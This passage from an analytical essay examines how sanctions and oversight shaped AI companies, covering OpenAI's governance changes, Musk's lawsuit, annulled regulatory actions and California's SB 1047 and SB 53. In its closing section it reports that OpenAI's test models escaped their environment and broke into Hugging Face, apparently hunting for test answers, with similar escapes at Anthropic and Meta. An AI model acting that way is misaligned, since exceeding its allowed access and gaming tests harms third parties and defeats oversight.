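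The clearest sign that OpenAI became less cautious is that it spent less time testing its models. It spent about six months on safety testing before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o, released that May, into about a week. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers only days, when they once had months. OpenAI replied that it had automated many of its tests and was balancing speed with thoroughness.

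Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and shorter tests are not necessarily worse. GPT-4 was a much bigger advance on its predecessor than most later releases were, so there was more to discover. OpenAI also had no close competitor during most of that testing. By 2024, Google and Anthropic had models of similar quality, and OpenAI could have lost its lead by delaying a release for six months. Google also cut corners, even though there had been no failed attempt to dismiss its chief executive. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing a safety report on the model.

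If Murati's account is right, there was also pressure to skip safety checks before the dismissal. The reversal may have removed an obstacle to a trend that competition was already driving. This is a weaker claim than saying the reversal emboldened Altman.

### New directors and a committee that can delay releases

Other changes look more like residual deterrence. In March 2024, when OpenAI published the summary of the WilmerHale review, it appointed three new directors and returned Altman to the board. It also adopted new governance guidelines and a stronger conflict-of-interest policy. These changes followed directly from the dismissal, since there would have been no review without it.

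The new directors came mostly from business, law and government. Campbell testified that she had worried that they did not have the same kind of safety experience as the directors who left. Kolter, who has that experience, joined the board in August 2024.

OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, two weeks after the leaders of the Superalignment team resigned. Altman was initially a member, so he helped oversee his own decisions. In September 2024 he left the committee, Kolter became its chair, and the board gave it the authority to delay releases.

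The committee has used that authority. Kolter testified that it had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" to a model, that its requests for more information had held up releases on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group otherwise critical of OpenAI, quotes this testimony from the trial transcript and calls it encouraging.

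Kolter was under oath, but he had an interest in showing that his committee works. OpenAI has not revealed which models he meant, what worried the committee or how long the delays lasted. A three-day delay to finish paperwork would hardly affect the company. If the committee had held back a major model while a competitor released one, OpenAI's acceptance of the delay would be much stronger evidence of restraint.

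Even so, the committee can postpone a release, which is a much milder sanction than dismissing Altman, and employees are unlikely to threaten to resign over a short delay. The 2023 board could question Altman or dismiss him, but it apparently had no established way to do anything in between. Braithwaite similarly recommends that regulators escalate gradually. The dismissal may have taught OpenAI's new directors that they needed a milder sanction.

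The stronger conflict policy has had less visible effect. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Musk's lawyers drew attention to OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman has a financial stake, including the fusion company Helion. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the nonprofit's ten directors, including Altman, have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor, for example, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. The two directors appointed in July 2026 run a bank and a financial services company, both OpenAI customers. A director whose business depends on OpenAI's products could find it awkward to delay them.

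### Twenty concessions

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company. A new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, would have run the business, while the nonprofit gave money to health care, education and science. The nonprofit's board would have lost the power to dismiss the chief executive, which it had used against Altman in 2023.

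This resembles the entrenchment researchers have found among executives who feel threatened. But OpenAI also had a financial reason for the plan. Altman testified that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. Investors may also have wanted the change more after the board dismissed a successful chief executive without warning. If so, the failed dismissal helped put the nonprofit's control at risk.

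The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, supervise charities and could have challenged the plan in court. Kathy Jennings of Delaware began her review in October 2024, as soon as news of the plan emerged. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge "after engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Rob Bonta of California. The two negotiated the details for several more months and allowed the restructuring to go ahead in October 2025.

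By Not For Private Gain's count, OpenAI made 20 concessions in return. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms most relevant to safety:

- When the new company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
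- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings.
- Within a year, at least one more of the nonprofit's directors must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission every year, and its senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a court in San Francisco would settle any dispute. Before the agreement, the committee's power came from a decision that OpenAI's board had made and could have changed. Now OpenAI must notify the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority.

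The nonprofit also lost a lot. Not For Private Gain's earlier *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) judged the outcome much better than the original plan but worse than the old structure, in which the nonprofit controlled the whole business. Shareholders can now remove a director of the company with a two-thirds vote, although they can remove no more than a third of the board in any year. Removing a director against the nonprofit's wishes would be hard. The nonprofit held 26% of the shares when the restructuring took effect, so if votes are proportional to shares, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to vote for removal. The group also pointed out that the nonprofit will receive extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which could tempt its directors to favour speed over caution.

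In September 2026, Not For Private Gain assessed how well OpenAI was keeping its promises. Lawyers and campaigners who had opposed the restructuring wrote the assessment, relying on public information.

| Not For Private Gain's rating | Commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The nonprofit appoints the company's directors, and its committee can halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | OpenAI's leaders meet the attorneys general regularly |
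| Partially compliant | 1 | OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 | A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board, and the company publishes its first annual report |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Directors consider only the mission on safety, the nonprofit gets the staff and resources it needs, and most of the company's directors are independent |

The group confirmed that OpenAI was keeping five of the 20 commitments and found no definite violations of the rest. It could not confirm the other 15 because OpenAI publishes so little about them. For example, the contract that gives the committee its approval right is not public.

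The group's main complaint is that the nonprofit can't use the powers it has. Kolter is the only one of the nonprofit's ten directors who doesn't also sit on the company's board. His committee's members are part-time directors, and there is no public sign that they have their own staff to help them oversee the company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs. The group also noted that OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, was 17 months old and didn't mention the committee's power to stop a release.

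OpenAI describes its arrangements more favourably. Taylor testified that the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit is a grantmaking organization. This reasonably describes where the researchers work, though critics also take it as proof that the nonprofit isn't doing its job. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation into the Hugging Face incident. It also paused some training in August 2026 and promised to update the Preparedness Framework.

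The formal safety limits on OpenAI are now quite strong, but there is little evidence about how they work in practice. The attorneys general did more than the 2023 board to secure them. They could have blocked the restructuring that OpenAI wanted, much as Transport for London could have blocked the licence that Uber needed. Now that the restructuring is complete, the attorneys general have less to bargain with. They can still sue to enforce the agreement, but they would have to show that OpenAI broke it, which is difficult because so many of its terms depend on what directors consider in private.

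### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in federal court in August 2024, arguing that they had betrayed the charity he had helped to fund. He sought damages and asked the court to undo the restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman from their positions. If he had won, a judge might have removed Altman after the board's own attempt had failed.

Musk originally made 26 claims in the case, and only four of those against OpenAI and its leaders remained just before the jury trial, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had dismissed three claims that Musk brought on the nonprofit's behalf, because he had no standing to represent it.

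The trial lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and it never considered whether his accusations were true (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). His claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment had time limits of two or three years (The Ringer, 2026). The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit (The Decoder, 2026). No decision on an appeal had been publicly reported by early December.

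Musk's lawsuit failed on a narrow procedural ground, so unlike the insider-trading ruling in *Newman*, the verdict did not change the law for anyone else. Another plaintiff could avoid Musk's mistake by suing sooner, but that is harder when a company changes gradually, because each step may seem too small to sue over until the deadline for the first has passed. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* predicts that an appeal would depend on when a reasonable plaintiff should have realized that OpenAI had changed. It also describes the case as a sign that private individuals can't easily enforce a nonprofit's duties. The ruling on standing supports that view and leaves the attorneys general as the main enforcers.

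Although the lawsuit failed, it burdened OpenAI. Its leaders spent days in court, and former colleagues called Altman dishonest in front of the international press. Jurors saw private texts and heard excerpts from Brockman's journal. The lawsuit also helped other overseers. Much of what outsiders know about the dismissal comes from it, as does Kolter's account of the two delays, which Not For Private Gain used when it assessed OpenAI's compliance. A failed action can therefore make the next one easier by raising the chance that someone else will detect a problem.

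These consequences seem unlikely to make OpenAI more careful. Days after the verdict, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI, then valued at $852 billion, was still on track for one of the largest stock market listings in history. Investors had heard the testimony and apparently either did not mind or had expected worse. OpenAI also depends less on a reputation for honesty than Arthur Andersen did, because its customers mainly want good models.

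Musk's motives weaken the deterrent further. He proposed a settlement to Brockman the night before the trial, and Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims. Musk replied that Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America" by the end of the week, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. OpenAI argued throughout that he was trying to damage a competitor. If a rival might sue a company regardless of how the company behaves, the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to behave well. Embarrassing testimony is also easier to dismiss when a competitor paid for the lawyers.

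Other AI companies may have learned the wrong lesson from Musk's lawsuit. He could sue because OpenAI had begun as a charity and made promises about its mission. A company that never promised to put humanity ahead of profit could not have faced these claims, so a new lab may be safer from such lawsuits if it promises less.

### How much the dismissal explains

The dismissal lasted only five days, during which the company did little except argue about who should run it. Its effect can therefore be judged only by comparing OpenAI's conduct before and after, which is difficult because much else about the company changed in the same period. ChatGPT was a year old when the board acted. OpenAI has since multiplied its staff and revenue, lost its clear technical lead and come under new safety laws in California and Europe.

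The changes to the board are the most clearly linked to the dismissal. Three of the four directors who had voted against Altman left as part of the settlement, and the review that followed led to the new conflict policy and the hotline. The link to the Safety and Security Committee is plausible but weaker. The new board created the committee two weeks after a very public resignation over safety, and might have done so even without the dismissal. The immediate cause of the 2025 concessions was the plan to restructure, which led the attorneys general to step in. Growth and competition could explain the shorter tests and the disbanded teams even without the reversal.

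Defiance is even harder to detect, because Altman's behaviour can fit both defiance and acceptance of oversight. He had reason to resent the people who dismissed him, and a defiant chief executive might have refused any new oversight. Instead, Altman left the safety committee after four months and, according to Kolter, OpenAI accepted the committee's delays. But he also supported a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control, and he gave it up only after two attorneys general intervened.

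OpenAI's case is enough to rule out some general claims. Oversight does not always collapse after a board backs down, because OpenAI's nonprofit now has, and has used, a specific power over releases that it did not clearly have in 2023. Stronger rules also do not guarantee that a company will be more careful, since testing times fell in the same years. It would take many such cases to tell whether a failed dismissal typically makes an AI company more or less cautious, and so far there has been only one.

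## Government sanctions on AI companies that were annulled or withdrawn

OpenAI's board backed down because its staff threatened to leave. Governments, by contrast, have lost sanctions on AI companies when courts ruled that an authority lacked jurisdiction or broke the law, and one agency withdrew its sanction after its leadership changed. The sanctions targeted OpenAI in Italy, the facial recognition company Clearview AI in Britain, and the writing tool Rytr and the AI developer Anthropic in the United States.

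### Italy's two actions against OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against OpenAI twice over the launch of ChatGPT. The first action ended within weeks and changed the product, while the second took much longer and seems to have changed very little.

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy. In April the Garante suspended the ban and ordered OpenAI to make a list of changes. Within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training, and introduced an age check, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

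The Garante kept investigating, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for violating the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public awareness campaign in the Italian media. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the alleged violations included failing to notify the Garante of the data breach and having no valid legal basis for training on personal data. In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the campaign. It suspended the fine too, on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount. A year later it annulled both.

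The annulment depended on when OpenAI acquired a European base. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European office takes the lead on cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such office when it launched ChatGPT, so every national regulator could act. It incorporated an Irish subsidiary four days after the data breach, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognized this as OpenAI's European base in February 2024. The court held that any case still open at that point should have moved to Dublin. The Garante argued that this rule covered only continuing violations. The court replied that judges would then have to examine the violations to determine which regulator could investigate them. The court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal.

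In March 2026 the Garante said it could not decide whether to appeal until it had seen the court's reasoning, which came out in May. It is unclear whether the Garante has appealed since. The Irish regulator could in principle take up the alleged violations, but the judgment does not require it to.

The emergency ban was probably more effective because OpenAI wanted access to Italy back, much as Uber wanted its London licence. The Garante lifted the ban after getting most of what it had asked for, so lifting it was not a defeat like the annulment. But one of its conditions was that OpenAI run an information campaign by 15 May 2023, and the Garante later accused OpenAI of failing to do so. ChatGPT was already available in Italy again by that date, so OpenAI had less reason to comply.

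The fine was mostly for conduct in ChatGPT's first months, some of which OpenAI had already corrected. It was also tiny for a company of OpenAI's size. It might have deterred OpenAI very little even if the court had upheld it, in which case annulling it removed little deterrence.

There is no sign that OpenAI withdrew its 2023 changes after winning in court. The overturned sanction may still be deterring it, but OpenAI may also have kept the changes because the GDPR still applies to it, the judgment did not affect the 2023 orders, and an opt-out setting is easy to keep.

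Other companies could learn from the case that a company with no European office when an investigation begins can choose a new regulator by opening one before the current regulator reaches a final decision. The court made no finding about why OpenAI set up its subsidiary. The Cross-Border Data Forum suggests that pressure from European regulators contributed to the move, in which case they helped create the defence that later succeeded against them.

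Moving a case to Ireland can also delay the penalty. PPC Land cites a claim by the privacy group noyb that by September 2025 Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had imposed on major companies. Billions of euros in fines were still under appeal, so the figure reflects delay and doesn't show how many fines will be upheld.

### Clearview AI in Britain

Clearview collected photos of faces from the web and social media and built a database that its customers can search. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, fined Clearview £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice over its use of British residents' images.

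A tribunal overturned both in October 2023. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), Clearview offered its service only to police and national security agencies outside Britain and the EU, and to their contractors. The tribunal concluded that British data protection law therefore did not cover Clearview's work.

The ICO appealed, and in October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that the ICO did have jurisdiction. The tribunal reasoned that immunity protects people who exercise a state's authority, not businesses that sell to states, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief*. It sent the case back for a decision on whether Clearview had broken the law. That December, Clearview won permission to challenge the ruling in the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). By then, more than three years after the fine, no court had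 decided whether Clearview had broken the law.

There is little public evidence of what Clearview did in the two years between the rulings, when no British order required it to change anything. The ICO still described the service in the present tense in October 2025, which suggests that Clearview had not abandoned it.

Clearview would probably have resisted the ICO even if the fine had stood from the start. It is an American company and, by the first tribunal's account, had no British customers, so the ICO had nothing to withhold from it. DAC Beachcroft, another law firm, notes that Clearview has had similar battles with regulators across the EU and in Australia.

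The effect on other companies could be larger. Between 2023 and 2025, foreign companies that scraped British people's data for overseas governments could point to a ruling in their favour. They now face a binding ruling against them, though the Court of Appeal could overturn it. The authority kept litigating and recovered most of its power, as happened after the *Newman* ruling on insider trading.

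### The order against Rytr

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant. One of its features wrote customer reviews, and the company's records showed that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of them. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, accused Rytr of giving people the means to deceive consumers. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the case was one of five in a campaign called Operation AI Comply. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 an order banned it from offering any service for generating reviews.

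With Rytr's consent, the FTC set aside the order on 22 December 2025, a year after issuing it. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives a legal reason and a policy reason. Legally, the complaint had not described a violation, because it did not allege that anyone had published a false review written with Rytr and it acknowledged that the tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a customer to edit. On policy, the White House had told the FTC in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to review past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation.

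The FTC's leadership had changed, though no new facts had come to light. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had voted against the original order. In his dissent, he argued that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils and word processors, since people can also use those to write false advertisements. He may well have been right, but no court ruled on the question.

Other companies therefore learned more about the FTC's current leadership than about the law. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* interprets the decision as a sign that the agency will want evidence of consumer harm before it calls a practice unfair. That matters to developers of general-purpose models because much of the harm their products could do depends on how customers use them. But a future FTC majority could revive the old theory, and US states can still act under their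 own consumer laws. A company that plans several years ahead would be unwise to treat the withdrawal as permanent.

The FTC has told Rytr that its review generator was legal all along, so bringing it back wouldn't show that the company had lost respect for regulators.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing to allow certain military uses of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic saw the refusal as a safety measure, and the Pentagon as a danger to its operations. Whoever was right, the case can help show whether a punishment changes conduct even if a court later cancels it.

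US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said that if it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" or possibly use emergency powers to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

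Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the label the same day and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon then formalized the label under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin on 27 August struck down one of the labels the government had put on Anthropic, along with Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans. She found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" because the company had criticized it. Her evidence included an email that a senior Pentagon official sent Anthropic the day after Hegseth signed the designation, saying the two sides were "very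 close" to a deal. The government also later discussed using Anthropic's new model, Mythos, which Lin thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the government's case, which the majority largely accepted. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic could alter Claude to stop working during an operation. Its doubts grew after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, though Anthropic said this was a misunderstanding. Lin had found that Anthropic cannot change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it. The appeals court answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old ones forever.

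The courts disagreed partly because they were applying different laws. Judge Lin was applying one that covers sabotage by an adversary. The appeals court read the other law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails, whatever their motive, and said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The judges also disagreed about why the government acted. The appeals court found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

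Neither dispute is over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would grant it. Observers expected the government to contest Lin's ruling.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI did

The punishment does not appear to have changed Anthropic's position on the two restrictions. Anthropic had given up its other restrictions during private negotiations, before Hegseth threatened it with the label. It kept these two after the threat, after the label took effect, and after the appeals court refused in April to suspend one of the labels. It continued to cooperate with the government in other ways, such as briefing officials on Mythos and giving government partners access to it.

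The government's measures put pressure on Anthropic. More than 100 business customers contacted the company to express fear or confusion, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the US drug regulator. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, although it had an obvious interest in a high estimate. Lin limited the damage by blocking the widest measures within a month, and Anthropic's stock market listing went ahead in November.

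Anthropic told the court that giving up the restrictions would contradict its founding purpose. It may be a corporate example of the people in Paternoster and Simpson's survey whose moral objections outweighed any threat, except that Anthropic objected to doing what the authority wanted. Defiance theory does not explain Anthropic's behaviour, because the company held the same position before and after the punishment.

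Fortune reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. The timing is weak evidence that Anthropic's treatment frightened OpenAI into agreeing. A competitor had just lost a customer, which was reason enough to sign, and the deal probably took longer than an afternoon to negotiate. Hegseth had also told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. If that was true, they had made no similar demands that the punishment could deter. OpenAI's agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "safety theater" in a message to staff.

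No court had ruled when OpenAI signed, so its decision can't show how a reversal affects onlookers. The later evidence is mostly statements to the courts. Trade associations for government contractors said their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage open debate about the technology's risks. Both groups were supporting Anthropic, and neither reported that anyone had already changed their behaviour.

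The reversal was also partial. After the courts' first rulings in the spring, Anthropic could work with other agencies but not for the Pentagon, and military contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Lin's August ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, and the label that survived still excludes Anthropic from Pentagon work. A company considering a similar refusal would have to expect to lose at least its military business. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that Anthropic's replacement will have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, also argues that the appeals court's ruling leaves contractors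 unsure what counts as a risk.

For now, the case seems more likely to discourage other suppliers from restricting military uses than to encourage them to do so, even though one judge found the punishment illegal. That could change if the full appeals court sides with Anthropic.

### How much the grounds mattered

| Sanction | Why it was undone | Did the ruling or decision clear the company? | Who can still act? |
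|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's fine on OpenAI | Jurisdiction | No | The Irish regulator |
| Britain's fine on Clearview | Jurisdiction, until a higher tribunal disagreed | No | The ICO, if it wins the remaining appeals |
| The FTC's order against Rytr | The agency's new view of the law, and White House policy | Yes, but no court considered it | A later FTC majority, or a state |
| One of the Pentagon's two labels on Anthropic | Retaliation, unfair procedure and lack of legal authority | Yes, in one judge's view | The Pentagon, under the label that survived |

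These cases barely test the idea that a reversal on the merits weakens deterrence least. The two companies that won on jurisdiction already had little to fear from the sanction. OpenAI's fine was small, and the regulator had no practical power over Clearview. The two companies whose conduct was cleared had no reason to change it.

The two jurisdictional defeats ended differently. Britain's regulator appealed and two years later won a ruling that strengthened its position against companies like Clearview. Because the Garante lost, its powers passed to another authority, which may or may not use them.

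An authority that loses over the size or calculation of a penalty is in a better position than in either of these cases. Days before the Rome judgment, a court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million GDPR fine on Amazon over targeted advertising. The court largely upheld the finding that Amazon had broken the law, but ruled that the regulator had not properly assessed how much Amazon was at fault or whether the fine was proportionate. The Cross-Border Data Forum reports that the regulator can reconsider the case, so Amazon may still be fined.

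### Whether other regulators lost their nerve

European regulators became less active against ChatGPT well before the Rome court ruled. In 2023 authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations. After Ireland recognized OpenAI's subsidiary in February 2024, other European authorities that had investigated the company sent their files to Dublin. None of them has published a final decision on the launch period. The Cross-Border Data Forum's commentary recounts that, soon after the Italian fine, an official from another country said their own decision was ready and would appear imminently, but it never appeared.

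The retreat began two years before the annulment, so the annulment can't have caused it. The annulment may have made the retreat more permanent, since any authority considering following Italy's example now knows that a court would probably stop it. Regulators outside the EU did not have this concern. In May 2026, two months after the annulment, Canadian regulators found that OpenAI had collected personal data for ChatGPT without valid consent.

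In the United States, the FTC reversed the Rytr order because its leadership and the White House had changed their policy, not because it had suffered a defeat. The reversal therefore resulted from the agency's reluctance to act rather than causing it. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, describes the reversal as the FTC's first action under the AI Action Plan's instruction to review old orders. The FTC says it will still pursue companies that use AI to break the law or that mislead consumers about what their AI can do.

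Britain's regulator sounded bolder after its 2025 victory in the Clearview case. The information commissioner, John Edwards, said the ruling should give people confidence that his office "can and will act" against companies based abroad. He was promising future action, however, and the case was still unresolved when he spoke.

Some regulators have restrained AI companies in ways that leave less for a court to annul. In June 2024 the Irish regulator persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object and more technical safeguards. In August 2024 the same regulator asked Ireland's High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train its Grok chatbot, and within weeks X agreed to stop permanently. Italy has kept the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek out of its market with a ban like the one that worked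 on OpenAI in 2023. Each of these actions threatened something the company wanted to do next instead of relying on a fine. A negotiated settlement sets no precedent, however, so the next company learns less about what the law requires.

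## California's vetoed AI safety bill and the law that followed

Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, so unlike the sanctions on OpenAI, Clearview, Rytr and Anthropic, it never took effect. The bill could affect companies only by changing what they expected from later laws. California passed a weaker law a year after the veto, and in July 2026 an incident at OpenAI exposed a gap in that law.

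### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote SB 1047 for developers of the largest AI models, those that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026), the bill would have required these developers to have outside safety audits and an emergency "kill switch", and would have clarified their legal liability if their technology caused harm. They would also have had to write a safety plan before training a model and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could have fined the developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation.

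OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic concluded after some amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Eight of California's members of Congress urged Newsom to veto it. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) calls this an unusual intervention in state politics.

Newsom gave two main reasons for his veto in September 2024. He thought the bill might hold back "the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good", but he also thought it was too narrow. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his argument that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

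Newsom also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, so companies had good reason to expect another bill. This made the veto quite different from a ruling like the one in Rome, where the court found that the Garante had no power over OpenAI's case.

### What survived in SB 53

Newsom convened experts to advise on AI policy, and Senator Scott Wiener reworked his new bill, SB 53, around their recommendations, according to Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The experts called their approach "trust, but verify". Companies decide how to manage their risks and publish their decisions, and the government checks whether their claims are true.

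Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) describes its main provisions:

- Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must follow it.
- Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.
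- Large developers must regularly send the same office a summary of any catastrophic risks from models they use internally.
- Developers may not punish certain employees for reporting catastrophic dangers or violations of the law. Large developers must also let these employees report problems anonymously.
- The attorney general, and nobody else, can sue for fines of up to $1 million per violation.

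A large developer is one with annual revenue of at least $500 million. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

The new law kept SB 1047's safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection in weaker forms and dropped the audits, the kill switch and the liability rules. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. His later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), adds that late amendments narrowed which employees the law protects. The law mainly covers people whose job is to manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices something alarming has less protection.

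The maximum fine also fell sharply. For a model whose computing power cost $1 billion, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation, while the limit in SB 53 is $1 million. Even for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, that is only 0.2% of a year's revenue.

Industry groups fought the weaker bill as well. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed it unless amended, and the Consumer Technology Association asked Newsom for another veto. OpenAI also lobbied against it. These opponents may have learned from the first veto that lobbying works, but they would probably have lobbied anyway.

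*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, notes that New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to California's SB 53. It defends the law as a way to gather evidence while AI is changing too fast for detailed rules, but argues that California needs to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

In November 2026, Newsom's administration proposed restoring much of what SB 53 had left out. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) describes the recommendations, which go further than SB 1047 in some respects.

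| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since 2026) | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | The developer writes one before training | The developer publishes one and must follow it | The state sets minimum standards for every developer |
| Outside checks | A yearly audit | None required | Independent testing during training, development and deployment |
| Emergency shutdown | The developer must be able to shut a model down | None required | The state can order a shutdown |
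| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, for a narrow set of incidents | More kinds of incident |
| AI that designs its successor | No specific limit | No specific limit | The state can cap its development and use |

### A break-in that the law did not cover

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The models had apparently been looking for answers to their test. Hugging Face had announced the break-in five days earlier without knowing who was responsible. It had stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI realized its models were the cause.

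SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. According to KQED, developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Pho reports that state officials also said the break-in fell below the law's reporting threshold. Even when a company must report an incident, it reports to the state, not the public.

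OpenAI revealed the incident anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI's disclosure is limited evidence that companies will be open about such failures without a legal duty, because it had little choice once Hugging Face had gone public and someone had alerted the FBI. Nobody outside the companies knows how many escapes went unreported because no victim noticed them.

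In July, Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong, though he thought lawmakers had more to do. By September he was arguing that Newsom should have signed the original bill, which would have covered the incident. The two positions are compatible, since SB 53 could be the best law Newsom was willing to sign in 2025 and still be worse than the bill he vetoed.

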